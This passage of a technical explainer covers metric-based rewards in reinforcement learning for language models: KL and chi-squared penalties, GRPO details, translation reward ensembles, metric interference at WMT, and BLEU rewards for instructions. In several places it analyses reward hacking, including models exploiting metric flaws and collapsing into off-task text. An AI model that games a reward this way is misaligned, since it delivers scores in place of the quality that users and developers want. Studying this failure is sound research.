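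The made-up metric from earlier correlates at 0.96 with quality but gives a high score to a worthless trick output, which the starting model writes once in 1,000 times. If a policy writes the trick 10 per cent of the time, its average score rises by 0.49 standard deviations. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.37 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is 9.8. Under the formula, quality could fall by up to 0.40 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 0.39.

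The penalty also changes the optimal policy. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\chi^2$, this policy multiplies each starting probability by $1 + (r - \bar r)/\lambda$, where $\bar r$ is the starting model's average score, as long as none of these factors is negative. Probability therefore grows linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as with the KL penalty. For the plain, better and gibberish outputs above, $\lambda = 0.05$ gives probabilities of 6.4, 92.4 and 1.2 per cent. Average quality is then 0.435, while with the KL penalty it does not exceed 0.37 for any $\beta$.

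That example suits the method because the rare output is bad. The guarantee is also weak for metrics that correlate poorly with quality among outputs for the same input, which are the outputs a reward has to compare. The divergence is also hard to estimate because it depends on the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, a ratio that can vary enormously between long texts.

### The KL term in GRPO

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. The simplest estimate is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ for each token, which is right on average but often negative for single tokens. GRPO normally uses another formula. With $u_t$ as the starting model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's,

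$$k_t = u_t - 1 - \log u_t$$

This estimate is never negative, and it has the same average as the simple one because $u_t$ averages 1 over the policy's samples. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, while the starting model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The simple estimates are 0.693 and −0.405, and GRPO's are 0.193 and 0.095. Both pairs average 0.144, the true divergence, but GRPO's vary much less.

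The original GRPO adds this estimate to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The gradient of $k_t$ is $(1-u_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Averaged over samples from the current policy, this equals $-\sum \pi_0 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, with the sum over the vocabulary. This is the gradient of cross-entropy training with the starting model's predictions as the target, so the penalty acts much like the mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues, with the starting model in place of human references.

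The difference matters most for gibberish. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gives it 0.0001, the factor $1-u_t$ is almost exactly 1, its upper limit. A penalty inside the reward would instead use the log-ratio, which is 8.5 for this token. GRPO's version discourages improbable tokens less strongly, so the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer describes its optimum exactly.

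Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes the effect of $\beta$. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.112, $\beta = 0.1$ has the same effect as $\beta = 0.0112$ on the original scale. When all outputs have nearly the same score, the penalty becomes even weaker relative to differences in the metric. A value of $\beta$ copied from a PPO recipe can therefore be much too low.

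### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL term, including DAPO, a well-known variant of GRPO that ByteDance released in 2025. Its developers expected a model to move far from its starting point as it learned to write long chains of reasoning, so they saw no reason to keep it close. Removing the term also saves memory and computation, because there is no need to run a frozen copy of the starting model on every sample.

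This choice makes more sense for a program that checks maths answers than for a text metric. The checker stays just as accurate when the model's style changes, whereas a learned metric such as BLEURT can become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

Training on the model's own samples should also keep it fairly close to where it started, even without a penalty. Suppose the reward is either 0 or 1 and a quarter of the starting model's outputs earn 1. Of all the policies that always earn the reward, the closest to the starting model keeps the successful outputs in their original proportions, with a divergence of $-\log 0.25 = 1.39$ nats. Policy gradient methods can reinforce only what the model samples, so they tend to build on outputs that were already fairly probable, whereas cross-entropy training on text from another source has no such tendency.

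The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* partly support this. PPO's limit on each update slowed the growth of the divergence. It also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why. But the divergence still grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The BLEURT-trained translation model also learned from its own candidate translations, and it still collapsed into producing a hotel review.

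Stopping early is the simplest alternative, but it needs a suitable signal. Wu and colleagues stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer improved, although BLEU is closely related to their reward. Stopping on a metric so close to the reward can fail badly, since the collapsed translation model had the highest BLEURT score of its run. Stopping when the KL divergence reaches a limit or when held-out metrics decline is safer, and the divergence can be measured without penalising it.

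A low learning rate also slows the drift. Paulus and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.001 for cross-entropy training, and Ramamurthy and colleagues also reduced theirs tenfold for the film reviews. Slower drift gives developers more time to notice a problem, but a long enough run can still reach the same exploit.

Entropy control prevents the policy from concentrating on a few outputs too soon. One method adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Another, used in DAPO, raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.20, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Both methods preserve variety, but neither distinguishes sensible variety from random words. This may be why Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 model became incoherent despite an entropy bonus.

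### What staying close costs

A KL penalty can preserve variety but reduce the improvement that the developer wanted. On the film reviews, it kept the text more varied, but people rated the continuations as much less positive. Korbak and colleagues argue that variety is useful even in translation, where the user needs only one good output. A model with a full range of outputs can indicate how uncertain it is, they say, and choosing among several samples often gives a better translation than taking the most probable one.

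The penalty depends only on the score and the starting probability, so it suppresses a rare excellent output as strongly as rare gibberish with the same score. If the text that scored 0.90 in the worked example were an excellent translation, $\beta = 0.3$ would still give it a probability of 0.6 per cent, and $\beta = 0.05$, which ruined the model in that example, would be the best of the three settings.

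## Combining metrics and checking the result: machine translation

Metric rewards are most developed in machine translation, because WMT's annual competitions produce many human ratings and many metrics trained on them. Developers now often combine several metrics in one reward, so that a model can exploit it only through a flaw they all share, and check the trained model with metrics left out of the reward. Both practices work only if the metrics have different flaws.

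### Eight rewards compared

Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya (2022), in *Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, trained a separate version of a small German-to-English model with each of eight metrics as the reward, then scored every version on all eight. They combined REINFORCE with some cross-entropy training. The table gives part of their results. ChrF measures overlap in short sequences of characters and, in this version, of words. STS BERT is a network trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning.

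| Reward | BLEU | ChrF | BERTScore | BLEURT | STS BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.73 | 54.27 | 58.47 | 0.064 | 3.654 |
| BLEU | 34.26 | 54.39 | 58.01 | 0.023 | 3.641 |
| ChrF | 33.90 | 54.45 | 58.69 | 0.067 | 3.657 |
| BLEURT | 33.85 | 54.44 | 58.92 | 0.076 | 3.660 |
| STS BERT | 34.09 | 54.62 | 59.10 | 0.070 | 3.684 |

The BLEU reward raised only BLEU and ChrF, the two metrics that match surface text, and lowered all six that use BERT or a similar network. A developer who used ChrF as the only held-out metric would have missed the decline. The ChrF reward raised all eight metrics, so surface matching alone does not explain the BLEU reward's failure. ChrF gives partial credit for a different form of the right word, so it probably separates similar translations better than BLEU does.

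BLEURT correlated best with human scores on ratings from WMT 2017, at 0.856, but training on STS BERT, which had a correlation of only 0.606, gave the best overall results. BLEURT's correlation may be inflated, because its training data included ratings from the same WMT task. The differences between rewards were also small, and nobody rated the trained models' translations.

### Why a mixture can help

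Suppose each of $K$ metrics equals the real quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $c$. The error in the average of the metrics then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{K}\right)$$

Averaging five metrics with independent errors cuts the variance to a fifth. With $c = 0.6$, the variance falls only to 0.68 of the original, and adding more metrics cannot bring it below 0.6.

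The same logic applies to exploits. Suppose a fair translation scores 0.75 on each of two metrics, while an output that exploits the first metric scores 0.87 on it and 0.10 on the other. The exploit ranks higher on the first metric alone, but the fair translation has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.485. This is roughly how adding a second metric stopped the BLEURT-trained model from writing hotel reviews. It would not have worked if the second metric had also given the reviews high scores.

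### TranslateGemma's five rewards

Google's translation team built TranslateGemma from Gemma 3, a family of open general-purpose language models, in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes ordinary training on example translations, followed by reinforcement learning. People wrote some of the examples for rarer languages, but the reinforcement learning used only synthetic reference translations. To make these, the team generated 128 translations of each source text with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used MetricX to select the best.

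Five scorers supplied the reward:

| Scorer | What it judges | Reference | What receives the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | Overall quality | None | Whole translation |
| AutoMQM | Translation errors and their severity | None | Marked words |
| ChrF | Character overlap | Synthetic | Whole translation |
| Naturalness rater | Wording a native speaker would not use | None | Marked words |
| General reward model | Many tasks, including reasoning and following instructions | None | Whole translation |

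MetricX can use a reference, but the team left that input empty. AutoMQM is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on errors that people marked in WMT translations from 2020 to 2023. The naturalness rater is the model that the policy started from, prompted to mark unnatural phrases unless the source text was also unnatural.

The scores need a common scale before they can be added. MetricX runs from 0 for the best translation to 25 for the worst, so the team reversed it, apparently by subtracting each score from 5. The team also doubled ChrF so that its scale roughly matched the others. If ChrF runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.5 in ChrF then counts as much as one point on MetricX. Sampled translations of the same sentence seldom differ that much in ChrF, so ChrF is probably a fairly weak check on MetricX.

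ChrF is also not fully independent of MetricX, because it measures similarity to synthetic references that MetricX selected. A fault that MetricX consistently fails to detect could therefore affect the reward through both metrics.

The span-level scores help with credit assignment because the team added them only to the marked tokens. The team then normalised the combined values across the batch. Suppose translations A and B are each four words long. A scores 2 overall, but AutoMQM subtracts 1 from its third word. B scores 1 overall and has no marked errors.

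| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, combined | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B, combined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, normalised | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 1.29 |
| B, normalised | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

Training makes three words of A more probable and the faulty one less probable.

### What the metrics and the translators found

On a test covering 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's MetricX score improved from 4.04 to 3.09, and it improved on every pair. This was almost certain to happen, because the team had already used MetricX to select training data and to supply the reward. COMET, which was not part of the reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4, and it also rose for both smaller models. The team took this as a sign that the improvement went beyond the target metrics.

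Professional translators then marked errors in translations for ten language pairs. For each document, the same translator rated every system's version. The table gives their weighted error scores, where lower is better.

| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
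| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

The translators rated the larger TranslateGemma above Gemma 3 of the same size on seven language pairs, about equal on the two pairs into German, and below it on Japanese to English. The team attributed the Japanese result to mistranslated names and found that other kinds of error had become rarer. For English to German, the MetricX score improved from 1.63 to 1.19, although the translators rated the two models about equally.

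The automatic metrics and the translators disagree more about the 12-billion-parameter model. It scored better than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both MetricX and COMET, with 83.5 against 83.1 on COMET. The translators rated it worse on seven language pairs, equal on one and better on two. The automatic and human tests used different texts and languages, which may explain some of the conflict. Still, COMET was the held-out check, and its scores supported a claim that the human ratings mostly contradict.

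The human evaluation is good evidence that the full recipe improved the largest model. It does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because it compares the finished models with the original Gemma 3 rather than with models that had completed only the first stage.

### Training without parallel text

Reference-free metrics allow training on source sentences that nobody has translated. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, applied this to NLLB-200, an open translation model that covers about 200 languages. They used GRPO with the reward

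$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{LaBSE}} + r_{\text{COMET-Kiwi}})$$

LaBSE is a network that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever their language. The reward is the similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation, and it is meant to catch fluent translations that change the meaning. On 5,060 translations, the LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi scores had a correlation of 0.528, so each added information. Both scorers had been trained on parallel text, and COMET-Kiwi on human ratings as well, but the new training run needed only about 1,000 English sentences and one GPU.

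The table gives the results for the version with 1.3 billion parameters, measured in chrF++, the version of ChrF that also counts words.

| Target language | Score before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 14.5 | 5.03 |
| Simplified Chinese | 21.8 | 1.12 |
| Yoruba | 24.5 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | 25.5 | 0.54 |
| Tibetan | 26.5 | 1.33 |
| Belarusian | 40.6 | 0.14 |
| Polish | 47.2 | 0.70 |
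| Bengali | 47.8 | 1.13 |
| Basque | 49.9 | 2.57 |
| Arabic | 54.4 | 0.68 |
| Czech | 55.2 | 1.29 |
| Turkish | 56.1 | 1.80 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | 2.30 |

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that gains tend to be largest where the model starts out weakest. But in their own statistics, the rank correlation between starting score and gain is +0.67 when Traditional Chinese is excluded, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. Starting scores are also hard to compare across languages, because chrF++ depends on the writing system. Traditional Chinese is a special case because NLLB-200 often confuses it with Simplified Chinese, so part of its gain may come from using the right characters.

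Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also trained the smaller, 600-million-parameter version on human translations of the same sentences. After three passes through the data, this raised the Basque score by 2.48 points, while the metric reward raised it by 2.93. For Arabic, human translations raised the score by 1.27 points and the reward by only 0.10. They attribute the reward's small gain in Arabic to a strong starting point and to COMET-Kiwi's weakness in judging Arabic word forms.

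The failure was more dramatic for Tibetan, where the small model gained 3.01 points in the short run but fell to a score below 2 in a longer run of 10,000 steps. All the translations in a group had begun to receive almost the same reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so trivial differences caused large updates. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping based on held-out text.

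Changing the strength of the KL penalty, or removing it, made little difference to the results for Basque or Traditional Chinese. The paper attributes this to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. Clipping may also have helped. The paper's formula compares each translation's probability with its probability under the starting model instead of the latest policy, so clipping limits drift from the starting model even without a penalty.

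People compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages without knowing which model wrote each translation. For Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained model in 68 per cent of pairs and the original in 8 per cent. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, they had no significant preference. With 50 pairs and no ties, one side needs at least 33 wins for a significant result, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

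Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also describe some systems built on larger language models. MT-R1-Zero's reward combines BLEU, which needs reference translations, with COMET-Kiwi, which does not. In SSR-Zero, the language model scores its own translations, and its scores can be combined with COMET's. GRRM addresses the difficulty of ranking similar outputs by judging all the translations in a group together instead of one at a time.

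### Choosing among candidates instead of training

A metric can also improve translations without changing the model. N-best reranking works like the best-of-$N$ sampling used for summaries, with a reference-free metric scoring the candidates. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric $u$ and treats the other candidates as stand-ins for the reference:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in C}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \in C} u(y', y)$$

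It picks the candidate most similar to the rest of the set $C$. If candidates A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.3, A wins with an average of 0.7, ahead of B with 0.55 and C with 0.45. (This leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself.)

*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) compared both methods with PPO training on English-to-German translation. COMET-QE is an early reference-free version of COMET.

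| Method | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training only | 35.45 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| PPO on BLEU | 35.55 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 76.1 |
| PPO on COMET | 35.90 | 86.7 | 44.1 | 75.7 |
| PPO on COMET-QE | 35.96 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| MBR with COMET | 33.58 | 88.0 | 47.9 | 76.5 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 31.46 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |
| PPO on COMET, then MBR with COMET | 34.92 | 88.1 | 47.6 | 76.9 |

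Choosing among candidate translations raised the metric used to choose them much more than training did, but it lowered BLEU by two to four points. Ramos and colleagues read this as possible overfitting to the metric. Training raised both BLEU and COMET, which suggests less overfitting, but the gains were almost the same whichever metric was used as the reward. Even the BLEU reward raised COMET by 1.3 points. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra training itself, and only a control run with an uninformative reward could show whether it did.

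PPO training took 288 minutes, after which the model translated the test set of 2,999 sentences in 5 minutes, as fast as before training. MBR needed no training but took 212 minutes for the same test set. At these rates, PPO takes less total time than MBR after about 4,200 sentences. The two approaches also work well together. In its first training stage, TranslateGemma learned from translations that MetricX had picked from 128 candidates, so it doesn't have to repeat the selection when translating.

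### When the check shares the fault

At WMT 2024, the translation model Tower-v2 used MBR with COMET and came first on all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human ranking. The organisers had based the automatic ranking on MetricX and COMET-Kiwi, not COMET, so using different metrics was not enough to prevent this mismatch. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference, which arises when developers tune and evaluate a system with the same metric or related ones.

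Metrics are related when they have learned from similar data or use similar networks. The correlations that Nakatani and colleagues report can show how much this matters. If two metrics each equalled the human score plus an independent error, their correlation with each other would be the product of their correlations with the human scores. The actual correlations are higher:

| Pair of metrics | What they have in common | Expected with independent errors | Actual |
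|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU and BLEURT | Both compare the output with a reference | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| BLEURT and BERT Regressor | WMT ratings as training data | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Sentence BERT and SimCSE | Entailment data for training | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| BLEU and ChrF | Surface matching | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Noise in the human ratings lowers every expected figure a little, but the gap is much wider for the three closely related pairs. The metrics in these pairs tend to give wrong scores to the same sentences, which is why ChrF did not reveal the damage from the BLEU reward.

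Pombal and colleagues looked for the effect in individual translations from English to Chinese. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 with the 70-billion-parameter version moved COMET and ChrF in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of sentences. Adding MBR with COMET to the small model reduced that share to about 63 per cent. Where ChrF did not change, COMET typically rose by almost two points, a difference that would normally mean people clearly preferred the new system. Using BLEURT for MBR also inflated COMET scores, but by less.

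Language models used as judges have the same weakness. When Pombal and colleagues used one, Prometheus 2, to choose translations from Chinese, the rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8. They also cite evidence that such judges favour text from their own model family, which is a reason to be cautious about TranslateGemma's naturalness rater.

One remedy is to check with a metric as different as possible from the one that chose the translations, but such a metric may be less accurate. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric matched human judgements when comparing Tower-v2 with the other systems at WMT in 2024. ChrF scored 0.596 out of 1. MetricX scored 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820, no better than COMET's 0.828, even though COMET had chosen the translations.

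Their own remedy is to train a small model to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose, and then use the prediction in place of the inflated score. For comparisons among the strongest systems, this raised agreement with human judgements from 0.678 to 0.685, and larger sets of metrics sometimes helped more. All these experiments concern decoding or the filtering of training data. Pombal and colleagues expect weaker effects when a metric influences the model only through training, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

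The 2025 competition repeated the pattern. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use reranking or MBR. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in that automatic ranking for all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then reported the human results, which placed the model considerably below the best systems, though still first among small open models. Its training included preference tuning, where metrics often choose the preferred translation, so interference is a likely cause of the gap.

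That automatic ranking already averaged five scorers, including two language models as judges. The organisers had hoped the judges would reduce the bias towards reranked systems, but some teams had used the same judging method as a reward. Teams can optimise for an ensemble published in advance, just as they can for a single metric.

### What would justify claiming a real gain

In a convincing test, people would compare translations from the model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version produced them. The earlier model should already have had the same supervised training, and a control run with shuffled rewards should show how much improvement comes from extra training alone. The test should include languages and kinds of text that the reward metrics score unreliably, since TranslateGemma's overall average doesn't show that it got worse at Japanese names.

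The sample has to be large, because human ratings are noisy too. When several annotators at WMT 2025 rated the same English-to-Chinese translations, their scores correlated at only 0.23. Having the same person rate every system's version of a document, as Google's team did, removes some of this noise. WMT (2026) still uses human judges to evaluate systems.

Held-out metrics are most useful as warnings during development. A good set includes at least one surface metric and one learned metric trained on different data. Developers should use one of these instead of the target metric to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Someone should read the translations on which the metrics disagree. Simple programs can also detect outputs in the wrong language, repeated outputs and missing names.

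By these standards, TranslateGemma has strong human evidence for its full recipe but not for the reinforcement learning stage alone. The NLLB-200 experiment isolates that stage, but human evaluators confirmed a gain in only one of the four languages they judged.

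## Metric rewards for open-ended instructions

Chang and colleagues tried BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference, as a reward for following general instructions, and it did better than one might expect. Two good translations of a sentence usually share many words, so overlap is some evidence of quality. Answers to open-ended instructions are much harder to score this way. If a user asks for four catchy headlines about renewable bio-energy, two equally good answers may not share a single four-word sequence.

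### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang and colleagues first checked BLEU against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They took 889 prompts on which the user had chosen a winner, had several language models write references, and counted how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

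| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users (%) |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6 for the larger reward model.) With 889 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between BLEU and the smaller reward model could be due to chance. BLEU also does more than reward length, since it beat the length rule by nine points and neither its n-gram precision nor its brevity penalty reached high agreement alone.

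Two of the prompts suggest why counting words works. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The preferred answer labelled both languages and gave 6.1 billion, as the reference did, and scored 0.18 against 0.10 for the other. Another user asked for a verdict in JSON, a structured data format, on some financial advice. Both answers correctly called the advice fraudulent, but the one in JSON scored 0.087 and the one in plain prose 0.027. All these scores are very low, but that doesn't matter for choosing between two answers, as long as the right facts and the right format tend to produce more matches than the wrong ones.

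The choice of reference writer mattered more than the number of references. A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72 per cent agreement, and the set of five added at most two points. References by the tiny Qwen model did worse than picking the longer answer, which requires no reference. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across reference writers, agreement tended to be lower when the mismatch in length was greater (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in a long text drown out the informative ones.

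On a larger set of 18,219 examples, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on maths and reasoning, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

These figures probably overstate how well BLEU works as a reward. Chang and colleagues left out ties, and the two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote normally come from different models, which probably makes them easier to rank than answers from a single policy.

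### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from the data used to train Tulu 3. People had written 45.2 per cent of the references, and language models had written the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO compared the scores of those eight answers.

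The table gives the average score over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The starting models were base models, which had not been trained as assistants, except that Llama first had to be trained for one pass over all 50,000 examples to handle chat prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
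| Cross-entropy, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8B) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

A random reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four, so the information in BLEU must account for most of the gain. This rules out the concern from the maths experiments that even an uninformative reward could produce similar gains. On the larger Qwen model, BLEU also came within 1.3 points of a reward model trained on human preferences.

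BLEU rewards compare less favourably with cross-entropy training. After one pass through the references, cross-entropy training trailed reinforcement learning with BLEU on both Qwen models and led on Llama. But one pass takes only about 156 update steps, while reinforcement learning on the same prompts takes 1,250. With equal steps, cross-entropy training was ahead by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller, and the two methods were level on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two is strictly fair. Still, cross-entropy training on good references could have produced most of these gains without reinforcement learning.

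The choice of prompts had a large effect. In shorter runs on 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest ones raised the larger Qwen model's score to 45.3. Randomly chosen prompts raised it to 40.7, and the easiest lowered it slightly, to 33.4. Hard prompts may help because they leave the model more room to move towards the reference. Training on 5,000 hard prompts did no better than training on 1,000.

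#### Facts and human judgement

Chang and colleagues compared the factual accuracy of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B using VeriScore, a program that extracts the claims from an answer, checks each one by web search, and combines the share of supported claims with their number. Although BLEU doesn't check facts, the version trained with it scored highest on two of three sets of questions and almost matched the best on the third.

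| Questions | Cross-entropy | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (100) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (100) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets, by 1 to 8 points. A plausible reason is that BLEU rewards names, dates and numbers only when they match those in a good reference.

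VeriScore can be wrong, though. When asked for the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who died in April 2022. VeriScore accepted the claim from the BLEU-trained and cross-entropy models, but rejected a version dated October 2023 from the model trained with the reward model. VeriScore also checks only whether claims are true, so a response can score well without answering the question.

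The human evaluation compared the BLEU-trained model with the one trained on the reward model. Two annotators judged 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Both were co-authors of the paper, but they had not set up the task or seen any outputs before. One found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs and the other in 52.5 per cent. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second annotator must have preferred the reward model's version in 47.5 per cent of pairs. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference. The evaluation found no sign of the broken or padded text that ROUGE once produced. It did not include the cross-entropy model, which would have been a more interesting comparison.

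### Why BLEU worked after earlier failures

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their experiments tested these explanations unevenly.

The case for stronger starting models is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A modern model already writes some fluent, relevant answers that training can reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.3 points from the BLEU reward, while Qwen2.5-3B gained only 3.7. Llama, which had probably seen few instructions in its original training, gained 3.1 even after its preparatory pass. Nobody has tried the same training method on a model as weak as those of 2015 or 2017.

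References got a direct test. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts several times, changing only who had written the references.

| Source of references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 data (people and models) | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

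The strength of the reference writer explains little here. References from a small open model were as useful as those from DeepSeek-V3 and nearly as useful as Claude's, while Gemini's brought no real gain over the starting score of 34.3. Length is a likelier explanation for Gemini's result. Its references averaged about 670 tokens, but training cut the model's answers off at 512, so the model often could not write enough to avoid the brevity penalty. The correlation between a writer's agreement with human votes and the result of training was 0.34, but there were too few writers for this to mean much.

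GRPO works well with BLEU's low scores because it compares outputs within a group. But minimum risk training already compared many translations of each sentence in 2015, so this can't fully explain the difference. Chang and colleagues did not try BLEU with an older algorithm.

Another possibility is that the runs were too short for training to expose BLEU's weaknesses. The longest BLEU run here lasted 1,250 steps, while the translation model that collapsed into a hotel review reached its highest BLEURT score after 5,750. Chang and colleagues list training time among the things they did not explore, and much longer runs are needed to tell whether BLEU stays safe on such tasks.

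The BLEU-trained Qwen models often began their answers with "Certainly!", the larger one 27.1 per cent of the time and the smaller one 51.6 per cent, although fewer than 1 per cent of the references contain the word. Training on the reward model produced "Sure!" instead. BLEU gives almost no credit for such an opening, so Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency that Qwen already had. That would resemble the peakiness effect in translation.

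### A second test, and a reward for selected words

Other researchers have since repeated the main comparison and found a less favorable result. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two Qwen models on 10,000 prompts with references written by GPT-4o-mini. Their averages combine scores on different scales from five benchmarks, so they are not comparable with those above.

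| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Jiang and colleagues replicated the large gain from BLEU and the tiny one from random rewards, but not BLEU's parity with reward models. BLEU was more than five points behind on the larger model, and it also trailed cross-entropy training. Part of the shortfall may come from choosing prompts at random instead of picking the hardest.

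The last row is their own method. It still rewards overlap, but only on words that matter. GPT-4o-mini lists the key points a good answer must cover and picks short keywords for each from the reference, about 15 per cent of its text in all. For each of the $M$ key points, the program finds the sequence of keywords $K^m$ in the reference $y^*$ and in the output $y$, and computes

$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}\big(K^m_{y^*},\,K^m_{y}\big)}{\max\big(|K^m_{y^*}|,\,|K^m_{y}|\big)}$$

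where LCS is the length of the longest shared sequence, as in ROUGE-L but counting only keywords. Small programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, check features of style such as length and formatting, and the final reward averages content and style.

The denominator penalizes repetition. Suppose the reference mentions "overfishing", "dams" and "extinct" in that order. An answer with only "overfishing" and "extinct" scores 2/3, while an answer that goes through all three twice scores 3/6 because the repetition makes its sequence longer. If the reward were just the share of keywords present, the repetitive answer would get full marks. Jiang and colleagues tried that simpler reward on the smaller model, which then produced extremely wordy answers, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Removing the content reward gave an average of 18.1.

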